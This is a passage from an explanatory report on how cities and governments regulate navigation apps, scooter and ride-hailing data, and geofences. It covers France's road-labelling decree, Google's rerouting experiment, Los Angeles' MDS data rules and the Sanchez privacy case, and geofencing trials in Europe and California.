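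The government replied in October that two databases would supply the information. Secondary roads would go into BD TOPO, which the national mapping institute maintains, but the institute was still planning the tool that would let local authorities edit it. Truck restrictions would go into DiaLog, which was also unfinished. DiaLog might later let authorities see which rules the apps had adopted and report any the apps had missed, after a waiting period that the government had not yet set.

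The complaint is therefore good evidence that the nuisance continued. It is only weak evidence that companies were ignoring official labels, because the planned channel for sending the labels was not ready. In slides from December 2022, the French geographic-data organization OPenIG (2022) had already noted that the decree could not work properly without a national reference database of roads.

Local authorities now enter their traffic and parking orders in DiaLog, which adds them to an open national database and passes them to digital services. By March 2026 they could also send orders directly from their own software, according to data.gouv.fr, the government's open-data site.

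A decree of March 24, 2026 deals with traffic rules that exist only on paper. The draft, the Ministère de l’aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation's *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, required road managers and traffic police authorities to digitize their existing traffic rules, whatever the format, but did not mention circulation plans by name. In June the transport regulator, the Autorité de régulation des transports, was still seeking views on which road data the rules cover (*Consultation publique sur le périmètre des données routières*, 2026). France has so far made more visible progress in sending apps its bans and restrictions than in sending them the milder "secondary" label.

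### Google's ten-city experiment

An app can be programmed to avoid certain roads whether or not a law requires it, and Google has tested how this affects traffic. The Physics Today news item *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) described an earlier study of rush hour in Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. The study found that total travel time would fall if some drivers accepted routes a few minutes longer, but this would take a great deal of coordination. A popular navigation app already provides much of that coordination because it advises so many drivers at once.

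Arora and Kreidieh, two engineers at Google Research, described the company's test in July 2026, when the full study appeared in *Nature Cities*. Google chose ten large US cities, partly for their congestion, and picked about 100 road segments in each that regularly had heavy traffic. For six months it alternated between the normal version of Google Maps and one that steered trips away from those segments if there was an alternative with a similar travel time on similar kinds of road. Fewer than 2 percent of the trips Google observed received a different route.

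The whole city switched between normal and altered routes from one day to the next, so that researchers could compare the city with itself on different days. This is called a *switchback design*. Giving the altered routes to a random half of drivers and comparing them with the other half would not work here, because both halves use the same roads. If the altered routes reduced traffic on a highway, drivers with normal routes would also go faster, and the comparison would miss most of the benefit.

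The days differ in other ways, such as weather, so the experiment needs many days. A driver who finds a good route on an altered day may use it again on a normal day, which would make the difference between the two versions look smaller than it is.

| Roads measured | Change on days with altered routes |
|---|---|
| Chosen segments | Speeds about 2% higher, fuel consumption rates 0.5–1% lower |
| All affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic | Speeds about 0.35% higher, or 0.5% at the busiest times |

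These are median estimates from a statistical model that pools information across cities and hours. A 2 percent increase in speed saves a driver only about 12 seconds on a ten-minute stretch of road, and a 0.35 percent increase saves about four seconds on a 20-minute drive. A million of those 20-minute drives would save more than 1,100 hours in total, and drivers who do not use Google Maps benefit too. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that each city could avoid thousands of tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

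The speed increase across all affected segments is the more important result. It includes the roads that took the extra traffic, so it shows that Google did more than move the congestion elsewhere. However, segment speeds don't measure how much longer the rerouted drivers' trips took, or the noise and danger that residents care about.

### A charge that nobody pays

Google steered drivers by raising what Arora and Kreidieh call the "perceived cost" of the chosen road segments. The software treated each segment as slower than it was, so it could rank a route that avoided the segment higher. The added delay resembles a marginal-cost charge, except that it is used only to calculate routes and drivers don't pay it.

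In the two-road example, an app could replace the $3 charge by adding ten minutes to its travel-time estimate for the back street. If all 1,000 drivers follow the app, they will split evenly between the roads, as they did with the charge, but they will keep the whole saving without anyone returning money to them.

The first few drivers the app moves lose no time. If it moves 20 drivers from the full back street to the main road, their trips still take 20 minutes, while the other 980 drivers each save 24 seconds. Google's test was close to this easy case because it used only alternative routes with similar travel times.

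Drivers have to give up more time to achieve larger savings. At the even split, each driver on the main road could save ten minutes by ignoring the app. A real $3 charge on the back street removes this temptation. The table shows what happens if the app adds its ten minutes but only some drivers follow it, and the rest take the quicker road.

| Drivers who follow the app | Their average trip (minutes) | Everyone else's average trip (minutes) | Overall average (minutes) |
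|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 20 | 14 | 15.8 |
| 600 | 18.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 15 | – | 15 |

An app with 300 followers achieves most of the possible saving, but all of it goes to people who do not follow the app, so its users would have good reason to leave. Van Dijck similarly warns that users may ignore their navigation altogether if a circulation plan's detours are excessive. Rotating the slower road among users, as Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, would share the delay more fairly but would not remove the temptation to disobey.

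A law could reduce the problem by requiring every app to apply the same penalty, so that no company would lose customers to a rival by complying. Neither the EU regulation nor the French decree requires this. Even with such a law, drivers who know the area could still choose the faster street. POLIS expects autonomous vehicles to follow their assigned routes more reliably than human drivers.

### Who chooses the streets

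Smith (2026) objected to the experiment in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article on the conservative site RedState, because Google had deliberately put some drivers on slower routes without asking them. The delays were probably small, since Google looked for routes with similar travel times. But people generally use a navigation app because they expect it to choose routes for their benefit, and a driver who is late for work might reasonably want to know that Google also has other purposes in choosing them.

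People who live on the affected roads have a different concern, which is that they cannot vote out the company that decides where the extra cars go. In Atlanta, Google's altered routes took traffic off the central highway and spread it over many roads, mostly around the edge of the region. Speeds improved overall, and each of these roads gained less traffic than the highway lost, but Google still chose which places got more cars. Its normal routes also send traffic down particular streets without asking the people who live there, so ending the experiment would not return that decision to the public.

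Google aimed to relieve congested roads by using others, but a city might have chosen differently. POLIS wants apps to keep through traffic on main roads, even congested ones, to protect the surrounding neighborhoods. The two aims partly overlap, because Google preferred alternatives on similar kinds of road and POLIS accepts spreading traffic among routes that take about the same time. They conflict when the only way to relieve a highway is to use local streets. An elected council can weigh faster trips against quieter streets and answer to voters for the result, but it may also push traffic into the next town, as people in Englewood complained that Leonia had done. POLIS therefore wants neighboring authorities to agree on the functions of their roads before publishing them.

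The two approaches could be combined. A city would choose the streets and set the penalty for using them, and the companies would add that penalty to their route calculations. They could test it as Google did, by applying it on alternate days, as long as the city also counted cars on residential streets. In August 2025, van Dijck wrote that a proposal for joint trials with navigation companies was still in preparation.

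## Requiring platforms to share trip data

Traffic sensors can count the cars on a residential street, but they cannot identify which are ride-hailing cars driving around without a passenger. The platforms have this information because their software assigns the trips. Some authorities therefore require platforms to share trip data as a condition of operating. Los Angeles imposed this requirement on rental scooter companies in 2018, which led to a dispute with Uber and then to a lawsuit over how much a government may learn about where people go.

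### What a city cannot see from the street

Suppose ride-hailing drivers in one district cover 10,000 miles in an evening, 6,000 of them with passengers. Their *utilization rate*, the share of drivers' working time or distance driven spent carrying passengers, is 60 percent. If demand falls and the same cars still drive 10,000 miles but carry passengers for only 3,000, the rate drops to 30 percent, while traffic sensors record just as much traffic. A council with only the sensor counts could not tell a busy service from an oversupplied one.

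*Shared Mobility Data* (2025), a National Academies guide for public agencies, lists other questions that require company data, such as which streets scooter riders prefer, which neighborhoods have too few vehicles, and how many scooters on the sidewalk have a dead battery. Monthly totals can answer the first two, but collecting the dead scooters requires knowing where they are now.

### One scooter trip in Los Angeles

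Scooter rental companies arrived in Los Angeles in 2017. Riders could leave the dockless scooters anywhere, and many blocked sidewalks. The city began requiring permits in 2018, and the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) gave them only to companies that agreed to report through the *Mobility Data Specification* (MDS), a data standard that vehicle operators use to report to cities and cities use to send rules to operators. LADOT's *Mobility Data Specification Information Briefing* (2018) lists several other cities as contributors, along with the scooter companies Bird, Lime and Spin.

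LADOT's *MDS API Technical Compliance Overview* (2020) sets out what a company had to report as a scooter went through its day.

| Event | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company puts the scooter on the street | Location and time | Immediately |
| A rider unlocks it | Start of the trip, with location and time | 5 seconds |
| The rider crosses the city limit | The crossing, with location and time | Immediately |
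| The rider locks it | End of the trip, with location and time | 5 seconds |
| The trip is over | The route inside the city, with a point at least every 30 meters | 24 hours |

These reports go to the city's own computers. They identify the scooter and the trip, but not the rider.

A one-mile ride at 10 mph takes six minutes and produces more than 50 location points under the Los Angeles rule. Metro Nashville's *Shared Urban Mobility Device RFP Data Reqs and Specs* (2021) asked for a point at least every 30 seconds, which gives about a dozen for the same ride, some 440 feet apart. It also asked for coordinates to at least five decimal places. A degree of latitude is about 69 miles, so the fifth decimal place corresponds to less than four feet, but a scooter's satellite receiver may be off by much more.

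### New York's ride-hailing records

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses ride-hailing companies as well as taxis, also requires regular trip reports. The files it publishes include the time and taxi zone of each ride-hailing pickup and drop-off, but not the route. There are about 260 zones, many the size of a neighborhood. Since 2019, the records for the largest companies have also included the fare and the driver's pay.

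The two cities needed different data because they were trying to solve different problems. Los Angeles wanted to find scooters that were in the way, which requires exact, recent locations. New York wanted to know how much ride-hailing there was and what drivers earned, and it later used trip records for its pay formula. Zones are precise enough for those purposes, and the data can be weeks old.

### Uber's refusal

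Uber owned Jump, which rented out scooters and electric bikes. According to Smart Cities Dive, LADOT found that Uber was not meeting some of its reporting duties soon after its one-year permit took effect in April 2019. Uber first blamed a technical problem that it expected to fix over the summer, but in July it told the city that it would withhold the trip data to protect its customers' privacy. An Uber spokesman also objected on commercial grounds, accusing the city of "demanding free ownership" of confidential data that Uber had created, LAist reported.

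LADOT suspended Jump's permit that fall. Brasuell (2019) relayed a report that Uber had sued and asked for a temporary restraining order, but a few days later the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber’s permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes* (2019) said Uber was threatening to sue. Uber also appealed to the city, which let Jump keep operating in the meantime.

A hearing officer upheld the suspension in February 2020, finding that Uber had no evidence of anyone using the data to identify riders. Smart Cities Dive reported that the decision also pointed to flaws in the city's argument. Uber planned another appeal, and its spokesman told KTLA that the company could meet the city's needs with near-real-time aggregated data. Jump received a six-month permit extension in March but stopped operating in Los Angeles shortly afterward, according to *Dockless Bike/Scooter Share Pilot Program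 Update* (2020) by LADOT's general manager, Seleta Reynolds. Uber withdrew its suit, so no court ruled on the company's objections.

### The riders' case

Two scooter riders, Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, sued the city in June 2020. They argued that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution and broke California law. EFF, a digital-rights group that helped represent Sanchez, argued on appeal that collecting the data was a search even if the city never attached a name to a trip (EFF, 2021).

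The case depended largely on how much scooter data resembles phone data. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally cannot claim privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had ruled that the government must respect people's privacy in phone-location records even though a phone company holds them. The police in that case had traced one man's movements over 127 days.

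In *Justin Sanchez, et al. v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation, et al* (2021), Judge Dolly Gee of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the riders' case. She accepted, for the sake of the motion, that someone might work out who took a particular trip, but reasoned that this would reveal only that trip, because nothing in the data links a rider's journeys to one another. To follow a person over time, the city would have to identify each trip separately, across several companies. She also applied the third-party doctrine, since riders know that a rental company tracks its scooters. Even if collecting the data was a search, she found it reasonable, because the city needed good data to regulate a new industry and the intrusion was limited.

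The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* in May 2022. Writing for the court, Hurwitz (2022) accepted that Sanchez had the right to sue but held that the third-party doctrine defeated his constitutional claims, because he chose to share his location each time he rented a scooter. A phone, by contrast, gives away its owner's location just by being switched on. Each scooter also passed from one customer to the next, so its location data did not follow a single person. The court added that people do not need a scooter to take part in modern life, as they do a phone. It upheld the dismissal of the state-law claim because the California statute did not let Sanchez bring that kind of suit.

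The appeals court did not decide whether the collection would be reasonable if it were a search, so the city won on narrower grounds than in the lower court. In its amended opinion of July 2022 (FindLaw, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*), the court left open what would happen if the city shared the data with police or used it to identify riders. It also acknowledged that two Supreme Court justices have questioned the third-party doctrine. The ruling gives cities in the Ninth Circuit a fairly firm legal basis for collecting scooter data, but it does not settle whether they should collect so much.

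### How few points identify a person

The riders' best evidence was a 2013 study of mobile phone records by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which the district court quoted. In a dataset that recorded people's locations hourly, to the nearest phone antenna, four points were enough to single out 95 percent of them. According to the riders' complaint, two random points were enough for about half.

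Those figures do not carry over directly to scooters. The researchers had a long series of locations for each phone, so anyone who knew a few of them could find the rest. A scooter record covers only one ride, but even that can be revealing. Suppose a woman sees her neighbor unlock a scooter outside their building at 8:05 one morning. If she can search the city's records, she will probably find only one trip that began there at that minute, and it may have ended at a clinic or a lawyer's office. If the neighbor makes the same trip every Tuesday, she can find those rides too, even though each was on a different scooter.

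Judge Gee thought that rebuilding someone's movements this way would take a lot of time and money, and treated that as a protection in itself. That protection is weak over the long term because searching and matching records keeps getting cheaper.

People outside the city government may also be able to search the data. The National Academies warn that some states' public-records laws do not adequately protect trip data from disclosure. In 2014, New York released records of about 173 million taxi trips in response to a request, with the cab numbers replaced by codes. There were so few possible cab numbers that a programmer quickly computed the code for every one. Other people then matched some trips to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs.

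### What each protection costs the regulator

A city can reduce these risks by collecting totals instead of trips. If 40 rides left the neighbor's zone between 8 and 9 a.m., the woman has 40 candidates instead of one. Totals can still reveal sensitive information when they are small or when only two companies operate. If a city publishes a total of 1,000 trips and one company made 600 of them, that company can work out that its rival made 400. With only totals, the city can also no longer enforce rules about individual vehicles, since a zone total does not show whether a scooter is blocking a wheelchair ramp. Companies that misreport are harder to catch too, because an inspector who takes a test ride cannot tell whether the total includes it.

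Delaying the data makes it harder to follow someone as they travel, and for some purposes the city loses nothing by waiting. Los Angeles already let companies wait a day before sending a trip's route. A delay would matter much more for enforcing parking rules. Under the rules that Reynolds proposed in 2020, a company could avoid penalty points by fixing a safety violation within one hour, or any other violation within two. With day-old data, the city would need patrols or public complaints to find a badly parked scooter in time.

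Deleting old trip records limits what anyone can later steal, leak or demand. LADOT's privacy principles, which TransportationOps summarizes, call for the department to aggregate, obscure or destroy data unless it needs the detail for a specific purpose. A city that keeps only monthly totals for each street can still compare the number of trips on a street before and after it builds a bike lane, but it can no longer find out where those riders came from or recheck a disputed bill.

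Another approach is for an independent organization to hold the raw data and send the city only the results. Ride Report, a private company, does this for its *Cities of Oakland and Berkeley*, a public dashboard of quarterly figures. The National Academies see this approach as a way to satisfy both sides, and a contractor that works with many companies may also be better at spotting errors. But the city depends on the contractor's methods and has to pay for each new analysis. T4America lists control over the data and its analysis as the main advantage of the city holding the data itself.

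Los Angeles kept the detailed data and restricted who could use it. Under its principles, the city's Department of Transportation (LADOT) may not give raw trip data to police or other agencies unless the law requires it, for example through a court order. A city can drop such a policy whenever it chooses. The Los Angeles City Council (2019) considered a motion to revoke the permits of companies that refused to cooperate with police investigations. City lawyers replied that police could not compel a company to identify its users without a warrant.

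### Withheld records and false pictures

Companies do not always comply with a legal duty to report data. In California, the state's Public Utilities Commission, not the cities, regulates ride-hailing, and it requires companies to submit data every year. In 2014, Uber left out some of the required data, including figures on requests for wheelchair-accessible cars and on where drivers accepted or turned down passengers. It argued that some of the information was commercially sensitive. The commission fined Uber's subsidiary $7.6 million in January 2016, after the company had handed over the missing data. For a company of Uber's size, the threat of losing its license to operate probably mattered more than the fine.

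The commission then kept the companies' annual reports confidential for years, so San Francisco's planners could not use them to study how ride-hailing was affecting the city's congested streets.

A company can also show officials false information. In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to avoid inspectors in places where its service was restricted or not yet legal. Uber looked for signs that a customer was an official, such as repeatedly opening the app near government offices or paying with a card from a police credit union. The app then showed that person cars that did not exist, or no cars at all. In 2014, inspectors in Portland, Oregon, tried to hail Uber drivers and could not get a ride. Uber defended the program as a way to protect drivers and deny service to people who broke its terms, but within days the company said it would stop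 using Greyball against local regulators.

Greyball falsified what officials saw in the app. There is no evidence that it altered trip records sent to a government, but it still matters here because cities often check those records by having staff pose as customers.

### Checking the reports

LADOT's inspectors looked for a scooter on the street and compared its actual state with the company's report and its app. Then they rented it and rode for more than six minutes and at least 1,200 feet. They checked whether the city had received notice when the scooter was unlocked and locked, and a day later they checked whether it had received the route.

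Inspectors can catch careless or widespread underreporting fairly cheaply by taking test rides and checking whether the company reports them. If a company left out 5 percent of its trips at random, 20 test rides would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one missing trip, and 60 would have a 95 percent chance. But a company that recognized the inspectors could report all of their rides and leave out other people's. Inspectors therefore need to use ordinary accounts, phones and payment cards, and change them often.

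A city can also use evidence that the company does not control. It can send people to count parked scooters in a few districts, or compare the company's reports with complaints from residents. San Francisco estimated ride-hailing trips without using the companies' records. Researchers at Northeastern University repeatedly queried the Uber and Lyft apps for the nearby cars that any customer could see, and inferred a trip when a car disappeared from view. From this data, the city's transportation authority estimated that the two services made about 170,000 trips within San Francisco on a typical weekday in late 2016. The method's great advantage was that the city needed no one's permission to use it. However, it could not reveal fares or passengers' destinations, and it would fail if a company showed the researchers fake cars.

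All of this takes staff. Reynolds put the cost of the Los Angeles program at almost $3 million a year, including $295,000 for field enforcement. A small town might collect the same data but have nobody to check it.

### What Los Angeles did with its data

Riders took 10.3 million trips during the city's one-year pilot. LADOT had allowed each company up to 10,500 vehicles but never saw one deploy more than 6,000. After studying ridership and crowding, it proposed a basic limit of 3,500, and a higher one for companies that served neglected areas well.

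The data also showed that an incentive had failed. The city had charged companies less for vehicles in disadvantaged communities, but the companies mostly chose communities next to busy areas and left some others with no vehicles. LADOT proposed requiring any company that wanted to operate in the most popular districts to place 5 percent of its fleet in underserved zones. It also built a protected bike lane on 7th Street downtown, for about $230,000, after seeing 5,000 to 7,000 scooter and bike trips there each month.

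Fleet counts and monthly totals by zone and street would have been enough for all of these decisions, without records of individual trips. The case for detailed, real-time data rests on enforcement, but LADOT made less use of the pilot's data for that purpose. Although it could see where scooters were in real time, its main penalties were to cut a company's fleet or suspend its permit, which are too severe for a badly parked scooter. Reynolds concluded that the program needed a scale of fines. Some companies had also fitted sensors to detect tipped-over scooters, but LADOT held off requiring them because the readings were unreliable and companies could manipulate them.

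### The standard in 2026

LADOT counted about 90 cities using MDS in July 2020. POLIS's *Technical Tutorial* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,200 cities and public agencies, with over 200 companies supplying data. That may overstate how many governments receive the data, because a similar figure in Schnuerle's *Web conference notes, 2025.09.25 (MDS Working Group)* (2025) refers to the cities where the companies operate. Bergen, Norway, a newer user, had over 6,000 scooters and no rules for them when it turned to MDS. It has since begun extending MDS to taxis, shared cars and delivery robots.

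The Open Mobility Foundation, a nonprofit led by cities, now runs the standard. The standard's second major version moved the route out of the main trip record, leaving only the start and end (Open Mobility Foundation, *Release 2023-12-18*, 2023). That makes it easier for a city to request the route or the endpoints separately. The foundation has also published guidance on using the standard under EU data-protection law (EU Urban Mobility Observatory, *Open Mobility Foundation releases guidance for using Mobility Data Specification*, 2022).

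The next version, 2.1, adds data on crashes, deliveries and driverless taxis (Schnuerle, 2026, *OMF MDS 2.1 Release Candidate*). It was awaiting the foundation's final approval in May 2026, but Schnuerle reported that cities were already presenting uses for it. Boston, for example, has an ordinance that requires data on delivery vehicles.

In 2025 the National Academies still found no comparable standard for ride-hailing. Scooters came later, when cities knew better what data to ask for and had the legal power to require it. Ride-hailing companies had also persuaded several states to stop local governments from collecting their data, and a common format is of little use to a city that cannot require companies to provide the data.

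## Geofences and traffic rules written for software

Cities can also use the Mobility Data Specification to send operators software-readable rules. Many of these rules depend on a *geofence*, a boundary on a digital map that triggers a rule when a device or vehicle crosses it. A geofence can act on the vehicle itself, for example by slowing a rental scooter in a crowded square, whereas a traffic circulation plan only changes the advice a driver receives. A geofence is only as accurate as the vehicle's estimate of its position, and it affects only the companies that apply it.

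### How a geofence works

The boundary is a polygon, which a computer stores as a list of corner coordinates. The vehicle or the rider's phone estimates its position from satellite signals, and software checks whether that point lies inside the polygon. One common method is to draw a line outward from the point and count how many sides of the polygon it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. The software then looks up the rule for that area and hour and acts on it.

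What a company can do about a restricted area depends on what it controls. A scooter company can cut the motor's power, or keep the rental running until the rider parks somewhere else. In 2018, LADOT planned to use MDS to stop riders from ending a trip outside a proper parking area. A ride-hailing company can move the pick-up point in its app to a loading zone around the corner, although the driver may still pull over early. A driverless taxi company can remove the area from the routes its cars may take.

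### A slow zone beside a bike lane

Stockholm tested geofences with its scooter companies in 2020 and 2021. The City of Stockholm's *Data driven regulation of Micromobility* (2022) gives a typical position error of 5 to 10 meters, and up to 20 in some places. Errors are larger on narrow streets, where signals bounce between tall buildings. Satellite positioning also has trouble distinguishing a bridge from the road beneath it.

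Suppose a city wants scooters to slow down on a 4-meter-wide sidewalk with buildings on one side and a 2-meter-wide bike lane on the other. One rider is in the middle of the sidewalk and another in the middle of the bike lane. If the sideways error in location readings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 meters, about two-thirds of readings fall within 5 meters of the true position. The table shows how often each rider would appear to be inside the zone.

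| Slow zone | Position error | Sidewalk rider appears inside | Bike-lane rider appears inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk only | 5 m | 31% | 26% |
| Sidewalk and 10 m of the buildings | 5 m | 65% | 42% |
| Sidewalk and 10 m on both sides | 5 m | 98% | 96% |
| Sidewalk only | 1 m | 95% | 16% |

If the zone covers only the sidewalk, the software slows riders on the sidewalk and riders in the bike lane almost equally often. With a wider zone, it slows nearly everyone on the sidewalk, but also nearly everyone in the bike lane. The software can distinguish the two groups well only if it has more accurate position data.

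In Stockholm, a slow zone on a sidewalk partly took effect in the neighboring bike lane and made scooters there slow down abruptly. On Götgatspuckeln, a street shared with pedestrians, scooters sometimes weren't slowed because their recorded positions were wrong. The city solved this by extending the zone over the buildings on both sides, which did no harm because nobody rides there.

An accurate geofence can still be dangerous if it takes effect too suddenly. When riders crossed Drottninggatan, a pedestrian street in Stockholm with a limit of 6 km/h, their scooters braked sharply, which caused some incidents. The city then split the zone to leave gaps at the intersections. In London, the transport authority received weekly reports of scooters losing power on the road after touching the edge of a zone. According to figures quoted by Cities Today, this affected 15 percent of rides, and 40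 percent of the affected riders did not take another trip. The 40 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many other riders also took no further trips. Two London boroughs removed their scooter geofences and reported no safety incidents.

Slower scooters may also lead people to ride on the sidewalk. Cicchino, Chaudhary and Solomon (2024), in *How are e-scooter speed limiter settings associated with user behavior?*, observed 2,004 riders in Washington, DC, where rental scooters were limited to 10 mph, and in Austin, Texas, where the limit was 20 mph. On streets without bike lanes, riders in Washington were 51 percent more likely to use the sidewalk than riders in Austin, after adjusting for differences between the locations. These limits were citywide, and the two cities may differ in other ways, but a slow zone on a busy road could plausibly have the same effect.

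### How a city publishes a zone

MDS stores the shape of an area separately from the rules that apply there, so a city can draw a district once and reuse it in several rules. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, publishes its shapes as open data in *Mobility Data Specification*. In code, a summer speed limit on a waterfront might contain the following information.

| Part of the rule | Example |
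|---|---|
| Area | Reference to the waterfront polygon |
| Vehicles | Rental scooters |
| Limit | At most 6 km/h |
| Hours | Every day, 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. |
| Dates | June 1 to August 31 |

The same format can set a maximum number of vehicles or a time limit. Across Stockholm, no scooter could be out of service on the street for more than 24 hours or parked in one place for more than 72 hours.

An operator's software requests the current rules from the city's server and receives a map of them. *The Policy API*, documentation from Vianova, the company that ran Stockholm's system, describes how zone changes reach operators this way. But most operators in Stockholm had not connected their apps to the API. An employee usually had to copy each change by hand, sometimes in a regional or international office, and the city also sent out zones by email and as static maps. Copying by hand may be good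 enough for a permanent zone, but a zone for a one-day festival could be out of date before anyone copies it into the app.

### Checking whether operators comply

Position records are a poor way to check a low speed limit. If a scooter sends two readings ten seconds apart and each is off by 5 meters, in opposite directions, the measured distance is wrong by 10 meters and the calculated speed by 3.6 km/h. A scooter obeying a 6 km/h limit could appear to be going anywhere from 2.4 to 9.6 km/h. An inspector on the spot can judge more accurately whether scooters slow down. WABE's *Geofence Aims To Slow Down E-Scooters, But Some Don't Think It's Enough* describes an Atlanta city planner watching a trail to see whether scooters slowed from 15 mph to 8 mph.

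Parking records have a similar weakness. To avoid billing a company for a scooter parked legally just outside a no-parking zone, a city has to ignore apparent violations near the boundary. If it ignores those within 20 meters of the boundary, the enforceable part of a square zone 100 meters on each side is only 60 meters on each side, or 36 percent of the original area, and a zone 40 meters wide has no enforceable part.

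For this reason, Stockholm used the records to decide where to send parking attendants, rather than fining companies on the records alone. The attendants moved badly parked scooters a few meters and billed the operator 250 kronor for each. They did this 200 to 400 times a month in season, in a city with more than 20,000 scooters. Under an earlier scheme, a truck crew took scooters to a depot, but the penalties fell far short of the scheme's cost.

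The City of Stockholm suspected that scooter operators had better position data than they shared with the city, because their apps could combine the scooter's location with the phone's. A city could require more accurate data as a condition of a permit. Stockholm also planned to judge companies applying for 2022 permits partly on whether they made it impossible to park in a no-parking zone.

### Scooters inside and outside the zones

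At Hornsbergsstrand, a waterfront district in Stockholm, people were racing scooters along the promenade and filming one another riding them off the quay into the water. The city introduced a slow zone and a no-parking zone. Both kinds of misuse declined, but many of the parked scooters moved to just outside the boundary. The city mapped this shift but did not report how many scooters moved, so it is unclear how much the total problem shrank. It concluded that more no-parking zones would mostly move the scooters elsewhere.

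No-parking zones may work better if riders have somewhere else to park. Stockholm had already tried voluntary parking spots in 2019 and 2020, including about 500 that existed only in the apps. Fewer than 5 percent of trips ended at one, even though two companies paid riders 5 kronor to use them. In April 2022, Munich introduced 43 marked spots in its old town and banned parking everywhere around them, using the apps' controls on returning a scooter to enforce the ban.

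*GeoSence Report on Impact Assessment and Evaluation* (Leonardi, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that scooter parking in Munich's old town improved, and the city made 40 of the 43 marked spots permanent. The evidence comes largely from street observations, and the trial introduced the spots, a ban and geofences together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the geofences. The spots were about 1.5 meters wide. With the 5-meter error in the earlier example, a correctly parked scooter would appear within that width only about 12 percent of the time. The digital spot therefore has to be much larger than the painted one, so the software will accept some scooters parked outside the lines.

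A trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, measured the speeds of 20 passenger vans, rather than scooters, on both sides of the boundary. The city set up about 50 low-speed zones, mostly near schools and other places with a high risk of accidents. At first it only recorded the vans' speeds. It then added a warning for the driver, and finally a limiter that made the accelerator harder to press. The limiter started about 20 meters before the boundary to give the van time to slow down.

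With the limiter on, vans were speeding for less than 0.1 percent of their time in the zones, while speeding remained common elsewhere. But drivers had also rarely exceeded the limit in the zones before the warnings and limiter were introduced, and the three stages differed little. The trial showed that the equipment could enforce a local limit, but the low baseline makes it weak evidence that geofencing reduced speeding.

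### Pick-up zones in Seattle

Ride-hailing drivers often stop in a traffic lane when they cannot find space at the curb. The University of Washington's Urban Freight Lab tested a remedy on three blocks of Boren Avenue North in Seattle, near the offices of many people who commute by ride-hailing. *Testing Curbside to Mitigate* (2023) describes three phases. Researchers first recorded normal traffic. The city then replaced paid parking with passenger loading zones on weekday mornings and afternoons, increasing the zones' total length from 20 feet to 274. In the third phase, a geofence in the ride-hailing apps also directed drivers and passengers to the loading zones. Adding the geofence last helps to separate its effect from that of the extra curb space.

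Urban Freight Lab's *Seattle Tests Passenger Load Zones for Ride-Hail Vehicles* (2019) called the results promising but acknowledged that they came from "a very specific sample." But a news account republished by Urban Freight Lab reported no significant change in traffic speed, safety, or how often people had to swerve, step aside or narrowly avoid a collision. Measurements began in December 2018 and the comparison took place the next month, so the study cannot show whether drivers would have adapted over a longer period. It does not support the claim that a pick-up geofence relieves congestion.

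### Emergency orders to driverless cars

California lets emergency officials set up a temporary geofence that driverless vehicles must avoid. The legislature passed the law, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, and the section on geofencing took effect on July 1, 2026. Under the text published by FindLaw, dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send a vehicle manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message." The message gives a location, such as an address or an intersection, and how long vehicles should stay away. The official can extend that time if necessary.

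The manufacturer has two minutes after receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the statute sets no deadline for the area to be clear. At 20 mph, a car travels two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, so one that starts half a mile away could enter the area before its instructions change. Fire departments also need to plan ahead, because a manufacturer has up to 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages.

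The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies and others had objected that an earlier draft went further than the statute. The department changed its definition of an avoidance area so that it requires the manufacturer to issue the direction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) nevertheless describes the result more strictly, saying that vehicles inside must leave, no others may enter, and the company's permit can be restricted or suspended for a violation.

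An order to leave an area does not help if a car cannot move. On July 4, 2026, three days after the law took effect, more than 30 Waymo robotaxis got stuck in the parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). When a car is stuck, an official can call the company, which must answer within 30 seconds and have a remote operator who can move or immobilize the car. The statute does not require anyone to publish the geofencing messages or the fleet's response, so outsiders may struggle to judge how well the system works.

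A scheduled festival does not meet the law's definition of an emergency, which is a sudden and unexpected event. San Francisco restricted the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox around its waterfront during Fleet Week in October 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, reported that Waymo pick-ups and drop-offs were banned north of Lombard Street in the Marina district and that much of the Embarcadero was also off-limits. It was the city's first geofence for Fleet Week, but KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* noted that the practice was common at other large events. The state can impose longer restrictions, as it did when the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

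### Overlapping rules and missing vehicles

As a city adds zones, some will overlap. Munich's parking spots lie inside a no-parking zone, so an app has to let the permission to park override the ban. Within a single MDS policy, the order of the rules determines which one applies, so a city can list the exception first. That order doesn't resolve conflicts between separate policies published by two authorities. If the quickest way out of an emergency area runs through a street that the city has closed to robotaxis for a parade, someone has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

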